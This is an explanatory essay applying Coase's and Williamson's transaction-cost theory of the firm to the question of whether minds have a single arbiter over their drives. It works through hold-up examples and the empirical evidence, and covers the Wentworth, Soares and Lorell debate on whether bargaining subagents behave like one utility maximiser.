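# Markets versus hierarchy in Coase and Williamson as a model of unified control in minds

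## Why firms exist, and what the question means for a mind

The theory of the firm explains why people do some work under orders inside companies and other work by trading with one another. Economists call these two arrangements hierarchy and market. Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), asked why hierarchy exists at all. Oliver Williamson, in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), traced his theory of when hierarchy replaces the market back to that question.

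The question of why firms exist has a counterpart in the study of minds. Psychologists, neuroscientists and some economists describe a mind as a number of systems with different aims. A person may want both to sleep and to catch an early train, but cannot do both. Some central part of the mind may have authority over the competing systems. The systems may instead reach a kind of compromise, such as getting up early today and sleeping in on Saturday. Or minds may have no general procedure for such cases, because their parts mostly work separately and seldom conflict. There is no standard Coasean theory of mind to decide among these answers. Writers in several fields have developed parts of one, but combining them takes a good deal of argument by analogy.

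### Coase's question

Coase started from an inconsistency in the economics of his day. Economists taught that prices direct resources, so labour moves to where it earns more until the difference disappears. Yet a workman who moves from department Y to department X of a factory does so because somebody ordered him to. Coase asked why anybody gives orders if prices can coordinate production.

Goods can be produced without an employer giving orders to employees. Langlois (1984), in *Internal Organization in a Dynamic Context*, reprints a description of the Birmingham gun trade of the 1860s, in which the master gun-maker seldom owned a workshop. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent makers and handed them to a long succession of specialists (jiggers, stockers, hardeners, polishers), each of whom worked for him as a contractor. Factories with employees later displaced this system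 in most industries. Langlois distinguishes a contractor, who is paid for a fairly specific service, from an employee, who agrees to perform any of a range of services as the employer chooses.

Coase argued that firms exist because using prices is costly. A buyer has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. If he needs a service over a long period, he often cannot say in advance exactly what he will want. An employment contract avoids much of this because it replaces many agreements with one, which states only the limits within which the employee will follow directions. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of arranging, monitoring and enforcing an exchange, apart from the cost of producing what is exchanged.

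Command also has costs, or one enormous firm would produce everything. Coase supposed that organising becomes more expensive, and mistakes more frequent, as an entrepreneur takes on more. He concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. Suppose a bakery spends £40 a week on finding, haggling with and checking up on a delivery company, and running its own van would take £30 of the manager's time, so the bakery buys the van. If the manager is then so stretched that doing the accounts in-house would take £50 of her time, against £40 for dealing with an outside accountant, the accounts stay outside.

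The rule applies to one transaction at a time, so it allows a mixture of command and bargaining. Coase noted that the management of a department store may assign floor space to the different sections or let them bid for it. A mind could likewise settle some matters by command and others by bargaining.

Coase also rejected the economist Frank Knight's argument that uncertainty makes it imperative to concentrate decisions in a few people. Knight called this process "cephalisation", the zoologists' word for the evolution of a head. Coase answered that people with better judgement can sell advice, as they do to every business, without directing anyone. The same reply applies to a mind. A planning system's greater foresight is a reason for it to inform an appetite, but why it should have power over the appetite needs a separate explanation.

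### The Coase theorem

Readers often confuse this argument with a later one. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. The first steer destroys one ton of crop a year, the second a further two tons and the third a further three, and a ton sells for $1. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, a third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to give up the third steer, so he forgoes that $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps it only if it brings in more than its other costs plus $3. The law determines who pays whom, but it doesn't change the size of the herd. This assumes that the two can bargain at no cost and that someone has already settled who holds which right.

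George Stigler, Coase's colleague at Chicago, named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Coase had not meant to offer a theorem, and economists have never agreed on its wording, as Medema (2020) recounts in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*. In Medema's version, rational agents who can transact at no cost will reach an efficient allocation whoever holds the rights at the start. They will reach the *same* allocation whoever holds the rights only if further conditions are met, roughly that a party's wealth does not affect how much it would pay for the thing in dispute.

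The theorem describes a world in which firms would have no purpose, because command would have no bargaining costs to save. Coase used that world for contrast and gave most of the article to the real one, where bargains are expensive and a firm can replace them with administrative decisions. Applied to minds, the theorem implies that parts able to bargain freely over well-defined rights would get results as good as any central authority could give them. A case for central authority therefore has to rest on what makes their bargaining difficult or their rights unclear.

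### From traders to drives

Using a theory of businesses to explain a brain needs some justification. The psychologist Robert Goldstone, in *Building Inner Tools*, defends this kind of borrowing with what he calls the Reverse Parity Principle. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had proposed that a notebook or other outside aid counts as part of someone's thinking if it does a job we would call thinking if it happened in the head. Goldstone reverses this, proposing that a brain component counts as part of a distributed system if we would count it as part of one if it were not biological. What matters on this view is the parts and how they interact. One of his examples is a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. Researchers have used it to explain both human perceptual judgements and how ant colonies and beehives choose nesting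 sites.

Goldstone quotes two sceptics, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who put the chance of finding interesting regularities across people and their assorted memory aids at "slim to none". The ants and bees are a good answer to that general doubt. But the threshold model is justified because it fits each case separately, and the principle doesn't guarantee that the model of the firm will fit minds too.

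The economists Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, modelled the brain as two systems in conflict over information, time horizon and the pull of immediate rewards. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models attention, with a coordinator dividing a fixed stock of resources among systems that each have information only about their own needs. Both papers assume a hierarchy and work out how it would best operate, so they don't address Coase's choice between market and hierarchy. A speculative blog post, *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), applies Coase by name to future AI minds that can merge and trade abilities. It uses transaction costs and internal coordination costs to explain which components become part of one mind and which stay outside. This account concerns a mind's boundary, which needn't determine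 whether anything is in command inside it. Bringing work inside a firm puts it under a manager, but an animal's hunger and fear share one body whether or not anything manages them.

The analogy is clearest for shared assets. Drives and subsystems stand in for the traders, and they compete for the body, attention and memory. A pair of eyes, for example, can look in only one direction at a time. Experiments also show competition for attention. In those that Alonso and colleagues review, people who did two tasks at once reacted more slowly and made more errors, and their brains showed less activation than the combined total for the two tasks done separately. These results suggest that the tasks draw on a common resource that is limited.

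The concept of transaction costs applies to brains better than one might expect. Langlois cites the economist Carl Dahlman, who sorted these costs into search, bargaining and enforcement, and observed that all three come from a lack of information. Brain systems also lack information about one another. Alonso and colleagues point out that a stimulus reaches some systems before others, and that neural connections are scarce and take a lot of energy to run. Taken together, the two literatures suggest that brain systems would face something like transaction costs, though neither draws that inference.

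Internal bargaining then stands in for the market, and a part with the power to decide for management, though both matches are looser. Regions of the lateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, become more active when people do two tasks at once, and Alonso and colleagues take this as support for a coordinator. They add that the coordinator is not a physical organ and may be spread over several regions.

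One of the analogy's three serious problems is money. The farmer in Coase's example can pay for a smaller herd, and the payment both shows how much he minds the damage and compensates the cattle-raiser. Alonso and colleagues found no evidence of a means of payment in the brain, so their coordinator can only ration. It does best by guaranteeing each demanding task a minimum and granting more when the other task leaves part of its share unused. Drives might still trade turns at control, but such barter is clumsier than a price.

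A mind also has no courts. Coase insisted that no market transaction can take place until somebody has defined the rights to be exchanged, and hunger has no defined right to use the hands. If one drive gives way today in return for a turn tomorrow, no outside body enforces the agreement. This is as much a problem for comparing a mind to a firm as for comparing it to a market, because an employer's authority also rests on a contract that the law upholds.

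The third problem is that the parts of a mind cannot leave. In Coase's account, a firm has to do better than the market because its members can always go back to the market. In 1960 he contrasted the firm with government, which can avoid the market altogether. A central authority in a mind looks more like a government than a firm, since the parts under it cannot resign and no rival can take over their management. But the economist David Friedman argues in *Postscript to Coase* that bargaining gets harder as the number of alternative partners falls, because each side can hold out. He offers this as one reason why families run as small firms and not as markets. In a mind, a drive that needs hands has only one pair to bargain for. The lack of exit therefore makes central authority more useful to a mind, but it also removes the main check on authority that works badly.

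Williamson conceded that people had used transaction costs to explain any arrangement after the fact. His remedy was to compare the costs of alternative arrangements and to specify in advance what makes them differ, chiefly investments that lose their value outside one relationship (asset specificity) and the risk that a partner will exploit them (opportunism). An account of the mind has to meet the same standard. It must compare the difficulty of bargaining between drives with the difficulty of managing them, because the first alone doesn't explain unified control.

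### Parts, and three kinds of unity

Writers on minds use their terms loosely. The forum essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, for instance, describes its planning "subagent" as a module. In this report, a *subagent* is a part of a mind that we can usefully describe as having goals of its own. A *module* is a part whose elements interact much more with one another than with the rest of the mind, whether or not it has goals. The system that recognises faces may be a module without having goals, and a craving may behave like a subagent even though its machinery is spread across the brain. An *arbiter* is a part with standing power to settle conflicts among the others. A *coalition* is a set of subagents that act together by agreement, voting or bargaining, with no arbiter over them.

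People use "unified" to mean at least three different things. Unity of choice means that choices fit one set of preferences. A shopper who chooses apples over pears and pears over plums, and never plums over apples, has unity of choice about fruit. Unity of authority means that one part settles conflicts, as a referee does in a football match. Unity of structure means that a thing has no separable parts. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a single metal strip bends with the temperature and closes the switch, so the sensing can't be separated from the deciding.

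Unity of choice, unity of authority and unity of structure do not guarantee one another. Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser, bargaining without cost, choose the herd size that a single owner of both farms would choose, so they have unity of choice although neither commands the other. A referee who punishes a tackle in the first half and allows the same tackle in the second has full authority but inconsistent preferences. A coin has no parts worth separating, but repeatedly tossing it to choose between pairs of drinks would eventually select tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea.

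Much of the argument about unified minds concerns an ideal of unity of choice called the *expected-utility maximiser*. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and rates each action by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and a walker values staying dry with free hands at 10, carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting soaked at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and taking it scores 8, so she takes it. The definition covers only what the agent chooses, so internally the agent could be an arbiter with staff, a coalition that bargains perfectly, or a single unit with no parts.

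### What the rival views predict

If capable minds put their drives under an arbiter, the same mechanism should operate in very different conflicts, and damage to it should disrupt choices of every kind. More capable minds should also choose more consistently, because conflicts between drives are wasteful and an arbiter removes them. One version of this view, meant to explain human self-control, has a far-sighted planner managing short-sighted parts.

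On the coalition view, some conflicts between subagents persist however capable the mind becomes, and its behaviour depends on which subagents can block a change. Such a mind can become capable without behaving as if it maximised a single utility function. In a related account of self-control, a person's present and future selves bargain with each other.

People who think of minds as loosely joined modules expect dense connections within parts and sparse ones between them. They also expect conflicts to be settled where two parts meet, and damage to stay local.

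Coase's reasoning predicts that the choice between markets and hierarchy will follow their relative costs, and may differ from one kind of decision to the next. It gives limited guidance about what happens as the parts of a mind communicate better. Coase remarked in a footnote that an invention such as the telephone lowers the cost of both managing and trading, so firms may grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* makes the same observation about minds, and adds that firms and states have grown as communication improved.

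## Williamson's theory of when command replaces trade

Coase explained why firms exist, but not how to predict which transactions a firm would take over. Williamson tried to explain this in a 1971 paper on why manufacturers make some of their own parts and buy others. His theory identifies the features of a transaction that make trade cost more than command. It could be applied to minds by asking how far ahead the parts of a mind can plan, whether they would cheat one another, and how much each would lose without the others.

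### Three conditions

Williamson (1985) argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that trade runs into serious trouble only when three conditions hold at once. First, people have bounded rationality, meaning they try to choose well but have limited foresight and computing power. Second, some people are opportunistic and will pursue their own interest by deceit, concealment or broken promises. Third, many investments are specific, meaning they lose much of their value when their owner moves them to another use or another partner. If any one of these conditions is missing, an ordinary contract is enough.

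Suppose a carmaker buys door panels from an independent press shop. If both firms had unlimited foresight, they could write a contract at the start that covered every later change in design, steel prices and demand. Even a dishonest press shop would then be unable to cheat, provided that a court enforced the terms.

If the firms had limited foresight but always kept their word, their contract would have gaps, but one general clause would cover them all. Each firm would promise to disclose what it knew and to do whatever was best for the two together when something unexpected happened. The firms would still overlook opportunities and make mistakes, but merging would not fix that, so Williamson saw no reason for honest firms to merge. Other economists argue that command can be justified even without dishonesty.

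Finally, if the press shop used only general-purpose machinery, a quarrel would cost little, because each firm would find someone else to trade with.

When all three conditions hold, these remedies fail together because the contract has gaps, neither firm can rely on the other's promise to fill them fairly, and neither can walk away cheaply. Williamson (2005), in *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?*, treated incomplete contracts as the main consequence of bounded rationality and doubted that courts could make up for the missing terms. Both firms may know that the buyer caused a late delivery, but a judge does not, and each firm can tell the judge a different story.

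Williamson's assumption of opportunism is only that some people cheat some of the time, and that it is hard to tell beforehand who they are.

### How many partners become one

Asset specificity is the most important factor in the theory, and it takes several forms. A power station built next to a coal mine saves on transport, but it can't easily switch suppliers if the mine raises its price. A die that stamps one model of car door is of little use for anything else. Workers learn skills that only one employer needs, and suppliers add capacity that they would not have built without one large customer. Lafontaine and Slade's (2007) survey of the evidence, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, adds timing to the list, because some work has to happen in a fixed order and one missing item can hold up everything after it.

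A specific cost is different from a fixed one. Accountants treat a lorry as a fixed cost, but its owner can use it for another customer. They may treat staff training as a variable cost, although much of it is worthless elsewhere.

Specific investments also reduce the number of possible partners over time. Ten firms may bid for the carmaker's contract. Once the winner has bought the dies and its staff have learnt the job, the nine losers can no longer compete on equal terms when the contract comes up for renewal, and the winner has equipment that nobody else wants. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". It can happen without deliberate investment, because people who work together for years develop a shared shorthand and some personal trust. Williamson quotes the economist Alfred Marshall on an employee whose departure might cost a business several times his salary,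 though he probably could not get half that salary elsewhere.

The drives in a mind have no bidding stage, because they share one body from the start. By analogy, mutual dependence is the condition in Williamson's theory that minds meet most clearly.

Dependence on a trading partner does little harm while nothing changes, since both sides can keep to their original terms. Uncertainty gives them reasons to renegotiate. This hardly matters to traders with general-purpose assets, who can find new partners, but for traders with specific assets, each surprise may expose another gap in the contract. Some of the uncertainty comes from the partners themselves, who may hide their plans or misreport their costs.

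How often the parties trade also matters, because special arrangements for settling disputes are expensive to set up. A firm would not create a department to manage something it buys once in ten years. On the other hand, frequent trade makes a good reputation valuable, which helps the market work. Williamson and the economist Steven Tadelis later judged the overall effect to be ambiguous.

### A hold-up worked through

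In a hold-up, one party uses the other's sunk investment to renegotiate terms in its own favour. Suppose a supplier must spend 60 on a tool to make a part for one buyer. The part is worth 100 to the buyer, and the tool would be worth 10 in any other use. Making the part would create a surplus of 100 − 60 = 40, so both sides could gain.

Suppose, however, that they cannot settle the price until the tool exists, and that they then bargain on equal terms. Under the rule that Lafontaine and Slade use, each side gets what it could have had without an agreement, plus half of the extra value that the agreement produces. The supplier could get 10 by walking away and the buyer could get nothing. An agreement produces 90 more than that, so

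supplier's revenue = 10 + 90/2 = 55.

The 60 spent on the tool does not affect the bargaining, because the supplier has already spent it. A supplier who foresees a loss of 5 will not buy the tool, so no one gets the gain of 40.

If the tool were worth *s* elsewhere, the supplier's revenue would be *s* + (100 − *s*)/2, or 50 + *s*/2. This covers the cost of 60 once *s* reaches 20, so a tool that kept a third of its value would be worth buying.

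The bargaining in this example costs nothing, and the loss comes from an investment that nobody makes. Williamson was more concerned with what happens after the investment. Suppose the buyer promises in advance to pay 80, so that each side gains 20. This works until the buyer needs the part in a different shape. The supplier can then insist on the old contract, or demand far more than the change will cost. The two may haggle for months, or the buyer may not propose the change for fear that the supplier would take whatever the buyer gained from it.

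If the buyer owns the tool and makes the part itself, it spends 60 and gets something worth 100. But Lafontaine and Slade point out that theories of this kind often fail to explain why hold-up would be less serious inside a firm. An employee with specialised training can also demand more money once he is hard to replace. In a rival theory started by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, a merger can even make underinvestment worse.

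### The costs of market, hybrid and hierarchy

Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, compared markets, hybrids and hierarchies as ways to govern a transaction. The hybrid, which lies between the other two, is a long-term contract between firms that remain independent but bind themselves more tightly than ordinary traders do. One example is a 32-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. Hybrid contracts may let each side audit the other's books, or send disputes to an arbitrator, who can be quicker and better informed than a court and who expects the parties to keep dealing with each other.

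The cost of governing a transaction rises with asset specificity, *k*, under all three arrangements, but at different rates. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Specificity *k* | Market: 2 + 3*k* | Hybrid: 4 + 1.5*k* | Hierarchy: 7 + 0.5*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 9 |

The market and hybrid lines cross at a *k* of about 1.33, where 2 + 3*k* = 4 + 1.5*k*. The hybrid and hierarchy lines cross at *k* = 3. So the market is cheapest below 1.33, the hybrid between 1.33 and 3, and hierarchy above 3.

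Without the hybrid, command would replace trade at *k* = 2, where each costs 8. This case may be the relevant one for minds, because hybrids depend on auditors, arbitrators and, as a last resort, courts, and a mind may have nothing that does these jobs. If so, an arbiter might have to decide some conflicts that two firms would settle by long-term contract, and the parties to the others would have to bargain unassisted.

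### Incentives against coordination

Hierarchy has the highest starting cost partly because command lowers incentive intensity, which is how directly a part of an organisation gains or loses from its own results. A press department inside a carmaker has less reason to look for savings than an independent press shop, because its savings go to the company while the independent shop keeps its own.

The slopes differ because markets and hierarchies adapt to change in different ways. Williamson took adaptation to be the main purpose of economic organisation, and drew on two earlier writers to describe two kinds. The economist Friedrich Hayek admired how separate traders adjust to price changes without anyone directing them. When the price of steel rises, for example, each firm can economise on its own. Chester Barnard, a business executive who wrote about management, stressed deliberate coordination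 inside organisations. This kind of adaptation suits a carmaker altering the shape of a door, because the panel, hinge and window all have to change together and price movements are a poor way to arrange that.

In *Theories of Firm and Market Organization*, Tadelis and Williamson (2011) describe how Boeing left the design and manufacture of the 787 Dreamliner's fuselage to an outside supplier. The first aircraft arrived three years late, and in 2009 Boeing took over the fuselage work to improve coordination. Tadelis and Williamson chose this case with hindsight, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it.

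Tadelis and Williamson argue that combining strong incentives with strong command leads to conflict. A department that keeps its own profits will resist any order that lowers them, even one that benefits the company as a whole. Argyres (2009), in *Internal organization from a transaction cost perspective*, describes a problem of credibility, which is that managers who can give orders can always override the rewards they have promised. Hierarchy therefore relies partly on weak incentives, because a department on a fixed budget has less to lose by cooperating. Courts help by declining to hear disputes between departments, which leaves the boss's decision final. By analogy, an arbiter in a mind should be able to coordinate drives more easily when each drive's reward depends less on getting its own way.

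Tadelis and Williamson model the trade-off mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that no other supplier could take over the work, and *q* the probability that the contract will need changing. Adaptation is costly only when both happen, so its expected cost depends on *p* × *q*. Stronger incentives make the supplier work harder to cut production costs, but they make changes more expensive to agree on. In their example, the market does better when *p* × *q* is below 0.5, and hierarchy does better above that. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 70%, the product is 0.42 and the firm should buy the part. If *p* rises to 80%, the product is 0.56 and the firm should make the part itself.

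Incentives fall abruptly at the switching point in this example. The best market contract makes the supplier bear half of its production costs, while the best arrangement inside the firm makes it bear none. The model assumes that managers cannot take control of only the changes and leave everything else to the supplier. If they could, they would have most of the benefits of both arrangements.

### Obedience within limits

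Coase had noted that employees agree to follow directions only within limits. Tadelis and Williamson summarise a 1951 account of this arrangement by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In Simon's terms, a worker accepts authority when he lets the boss's decision determine what he does, and his "area of acceptance" is the set of decisions he will follow.

Suppose a shopkeeper will not know until Saturday morning whether she needs help at the till or in the stockroom, and the two are equally likely. Help in the right place is worth £100 to her and help in the wrong place £40, so a contract that fixes the job on Monday is worth £70 to her on average. If her assistant hardly minds which job he does, both can gain if he agrees, for a slightly higher wage, to do whichever of the two she chooses on Saturday, but not other work such as repairing the roof.

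Tadelis and Williamson think that employment is a poor starting point for explaining where firms end. A company can employ its own lawyers or hire a law firm that employs lawyers too. The two cases differ in whether the company makes its legal services or buys them. Economists have mostly tested the theory on such make-or-buy decisions.

### What firms do

Kirk Monteverde and David Teece published an early test in 1982. They recorded whether General Motors and Ford mostly made or mostly bought each of 133 car components. They measured specificity using an engineer's ratings of the effort that went into developing each component, reasoning that more development leaves the maker with more know-how that is hard to replace. The companies were more likely to make the components with higher ratings. Williamson's theory predicts this, but it would also happen if car companies were better than their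 suppliers at difficult engineering.

Paul Joskow's work on coal used a more tangible measure. A power station beside a mine depends on that mine far more than a station that can get coal by rail from several places. In a 1987 study of nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American electricity companies, Joskow found that contracts were longer when the station stood next to the mine, when the annual quantity was larger, and when the coal came from the West, where buyers had fewer alternatives. Because these companies had signed contracts rather than merged, the study supports the prediction about hybrids more directly than the one about hierarchy.

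By 2004 economists and management researchers had published more than 900 empirical papers on the theory. Lafontaine and Slade found considerable support in this literature for the claim that specific investments lead firms to make their own inputs. Firms also tend to make an input themselves when it is more complex or when their environment is more uncertain. The measures are often rough, because public data seldom include specificity and most researchers rely on inspection, interviews or questionnaires for managers. Lafontaine and Slade add that many studies do not deal satisfactorily with statistical problems, but they judge the evidence as a whole strong enough to overcome much of this doubt. Hubbard (2008), in *Firm Boundaries (Empirical Studies)*, also concludes that asset specificity affects whether firms make their own inputs.

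Evidence about incentives comes from the shops at the other end of the supply chain. A manufacturer can run its own outlets or leave them to independent franchisees, who keep most of the profit. Lafontaine and Slade use a model in which the best share of output for the retailer to keep is

share = *R*² / (*R*² + *M*² + *rV*).

*R* and *M* measure how much the retailer's and the manufacturer's efforts add to sales, *r* is the retailer's aversion to risk, and *V* is the variance of sales due to chance. If *R* and *M* are both 1, the retailer keeps half when there is no risk and a quarter when *rV* is 2. The studies support the model's prediction about effort. Companies use franchisees more where the franchisee's effort matters more, and run more outlets themselves where the value of the brand matters more. But the model also implies that franchising should be less common where sales vary more,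 and the studies find that it is more common.

Almost none of this research measures transaction costs directly. It tests whether firms choose the arrangement the theory predicts, which gives evidence about where the cost lines cross but little about how steep they are. The relationship also has exceptions. Ruzzier, in *Divided we Stand, United we Fall*, shows that high specificity can favour staying separate when a supplier has several kinds of investment to make. A supplier with good outside customers is most tempted to invest with them in mind when specificity is low.

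### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up is much less secure than the statistical evidence. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy almost all of its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at Fisher's cost plus 17.6%. It also acquired 60% of Fisher's shares, and in 1926 it bought the rest. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that General Motors bought the rest to stop Fisher from holding it up. Demand for closed bodies had grown far more than either company expected. Since the price rose with Fisher's costs, they argued, Fisher could profit by using too much labour and refusing to build its factories next to General Motors' own.

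In a 2000 article on General Motors' acquisition of Fisher, Coase argued that no hold-up had taken place. General Motors had owned most of Fisher since 1919, members of the Fisher family held senior positions in General Motors, and Fisher had in fact put new plants near those of General Motors. He thought General Motors completed the purchase to bring the Fisher brothers more fully into its management. As a young man he had also learnt that another company, A. O. Smith, made car frames for General Motors with highly specialised equipment and remained independent. In his view, a supplier that needs future orders usually has good reason not to cheat.

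Klein continued to defend a hold-up explanation but put more emphasis on a dispute over building a body plant in Flint, Michigan. Lafontaine and Slade leave the many articles on the case out of their tables of evidence because most are qualitative. The disagreement over the case doesn't change the finding that firms tend to make their own inputs when those inputs require specific assets, but it does bear on why they do. If Coase was right, firms with specific assets may merge because they need closer coordination, even if neither has cheated the other.

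### Power or efficiency

Hierarchy may also exist because it suits the people at the top. The legal scholar Sanjukta Paul, in *On Firms*, argues that the efforts of those in control to keep their position often explain hierarchy better than efficiency does. She draws on the economist Stephen Marglin's essay *What Do Bosses Do?*, which examines the origins of the factory. Adam Smith had praised dividing pin-making into separate tasks over having one man make whole pins. Marglin argued that this division also benefited the employer, because a worker who knew only one task could not easily set up as a rival. Some employers also hid information about their markets from workers and managers.

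Williamson accepted that Smith's comparison was unfair to the alternatives, since workers can divide up tasks without a boss, and he deliberately compared hierarchy with groups of equals. He still thought it more likely that later forms of organisation had displaced earlier ones because they were more efficient. Paul replies that the law favoured hierarchical firms over cooperatives and other kinds of association, so the firms' success does not show that they would have prevailed if the law had treated all of them equally.

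Williamson's position depends on competition to eliminate costly arrangements. He expected this to happen over five or ten years, but he admitted that the theory of the process needed more work, and he claimed only that fitter arrangements tend to survive, not necessarily the fittest. The parts of a mind cannot leave for a better-run rival, so the existence of an arbiter would be weak evidence that the arbiter was efficient, unless natural selection or a similar process had eliminated worse-organised minds.

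## The view that capable minds bring their drives under one arbiter

A mind may not need an arbiter even if it has one. Anyone who expects capable minds to be unified has to explain what a mind loses when its drives stay independent. Two explanations start from opposite assumptions about how easily drives can bargain. Williamson's reasoning favours putting one part in charge when bargaining is difficult. If drives can bargain easily, they can settle their conflicts by agreement in advance, and the mind will then choose as a single agent would, although no part commands the others.

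### If bargaining is costly

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that people are unified because they must act and have only one body to act with. She imagines the two halves of a brain disagreeing about what to do and each sending its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body would try to do different things, and neither half of the brain would achieve anything. The body also ties a person to the future, because a career or a friendship takes years, and whoever occupies the body today needs the cooperation of whoever occupies it next year.

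Bargaining over a single body is likely to go badly because neither side has another partner to turn to, so each can hold out. Friedman adds that both can spend a great deal of time and effort bargaining, and the deal may still fall through. An animal deciding whether to run from a noise doesn't have time to bargain.

By analogy with Williamson's theory, skills and plans make the problem worse. Suppose a woman has spent six years training as a surgeon. The training serves her ambition, her curiosity and her wish to help people, and it would be worth little in another career. If her desire for rest could block the final year's work, it could demand far more for letting her finish than it would have accepted at the start. A part of her mind with authority over all her motives could overrule that desire.

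Korsgaard herself concludes only that a person must settle conflicts somehow. The two halves of the brain, which she compares to a married couple, could do so by agreement. She notes that people seem normal in everyday life after surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, because the hemispheres find other ways to communicate. When one turns the neck to look at something, the other feels the tug and looks too. She models a unified person on a state, which needs a procedure whose decisions its citizens accept as authoritative, and that procedure could be a vote. To conclude that a mind needs a single arbiter, one must also assume that voting and bargaining waste more than command does.

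### If bargaining is cheap

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), has taken both sides on what happens when bargaining is easy. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that a group can choose sensibly without choosing like a single agent.

He was responding to the money-pump argument, a common defence of expected-utility maximisation. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) explains that such an argument is meant to show that people who break some rule of rationality could end up paying for something they could have kept for free. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start.

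Wentworth pointed out that a committee avoids this problem if its members must all agree to any change. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever it has. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that it neither prefers one of the two options nor is indifferent between them. It cannot swap its way back to an option it has left, because every member would have to approve every step. He added that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. One places the options in a space with enough dimensions that B is higher than A on every axis exactly when the system prefers B to A, and each axis gives one member's utility.

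His main real-world example was a financial market. Whether a market as a whole accepts an offer can depend on which traders hold the wealth, even if prices are the same, so no utility function over its total holdings describes its behaviour. He guessed that human behaviour also resembles the choices of a committee.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, changed his mind. Soares imagined a market of two people, Alice and Bob, who are offered two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would break even, so she could give him one pepper and both would be better off. Soares expected sufficiently capable traders to find a way to do this. He also thought the market's dependence on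 who holds the wealth would disappear if one described the market as having preferences about who owns what, not just about totals.

Wentworth replied that none of this would lead a pancreas and a thalamus to make side deals over energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems miss gains of this kind, and limited his claim to capable ones.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, developed Soares's argument with an example in which they share a pizza. These are their utilities for each topping:

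| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits the pair's choices. If each refusal meant indifference, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the pair's preference for pepperoni.

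Before the offers arrive, John could promise to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps. But one kind of swap may come up more often than the other, so that one of them gives up more than he gets. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with probabilities that leave the pair eating anchovy exactly as often as before.

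Their post gives no figures for this, so the table shows the chances, out of 64, of ending with each pizza if the pair start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings they do not have.

| Final pizza | No promises | Only John's promise | Both promises | John's always, David's two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
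| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both promises always took effect, the chance of anchovy would fall from 9 in 64 to 7 in 64. David would still gain slightly, but he would lose if he valued anchovy at more than 3.5. The randomised contract in the last column only moves three chances in 64 from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer however strongly David feels about anchovy.

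The pair now choose like one person who adds John's utility to twice David's, although neither of them is in charge. The total is 4 for mushroom, 7 for both pepperoni and anchovy, and 12 for sausage. Such a person would always swap mushroom for anchovy but would not care whether anchovy was then swapped for pepperoni, so the second swap can be left to chance.

Wentworth and Lorell then generalise to any system that prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and a third option, C. They argue that some randomised contract will shift the system's chances from A to B and leave C as likely as before. If the system has no such set of three options, its choices already fit a utility function. They conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, unless bargaining breaks down. The Coase theorem makes much the same assumption, that people who can bargain freely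 will not leave gains unclaimed.

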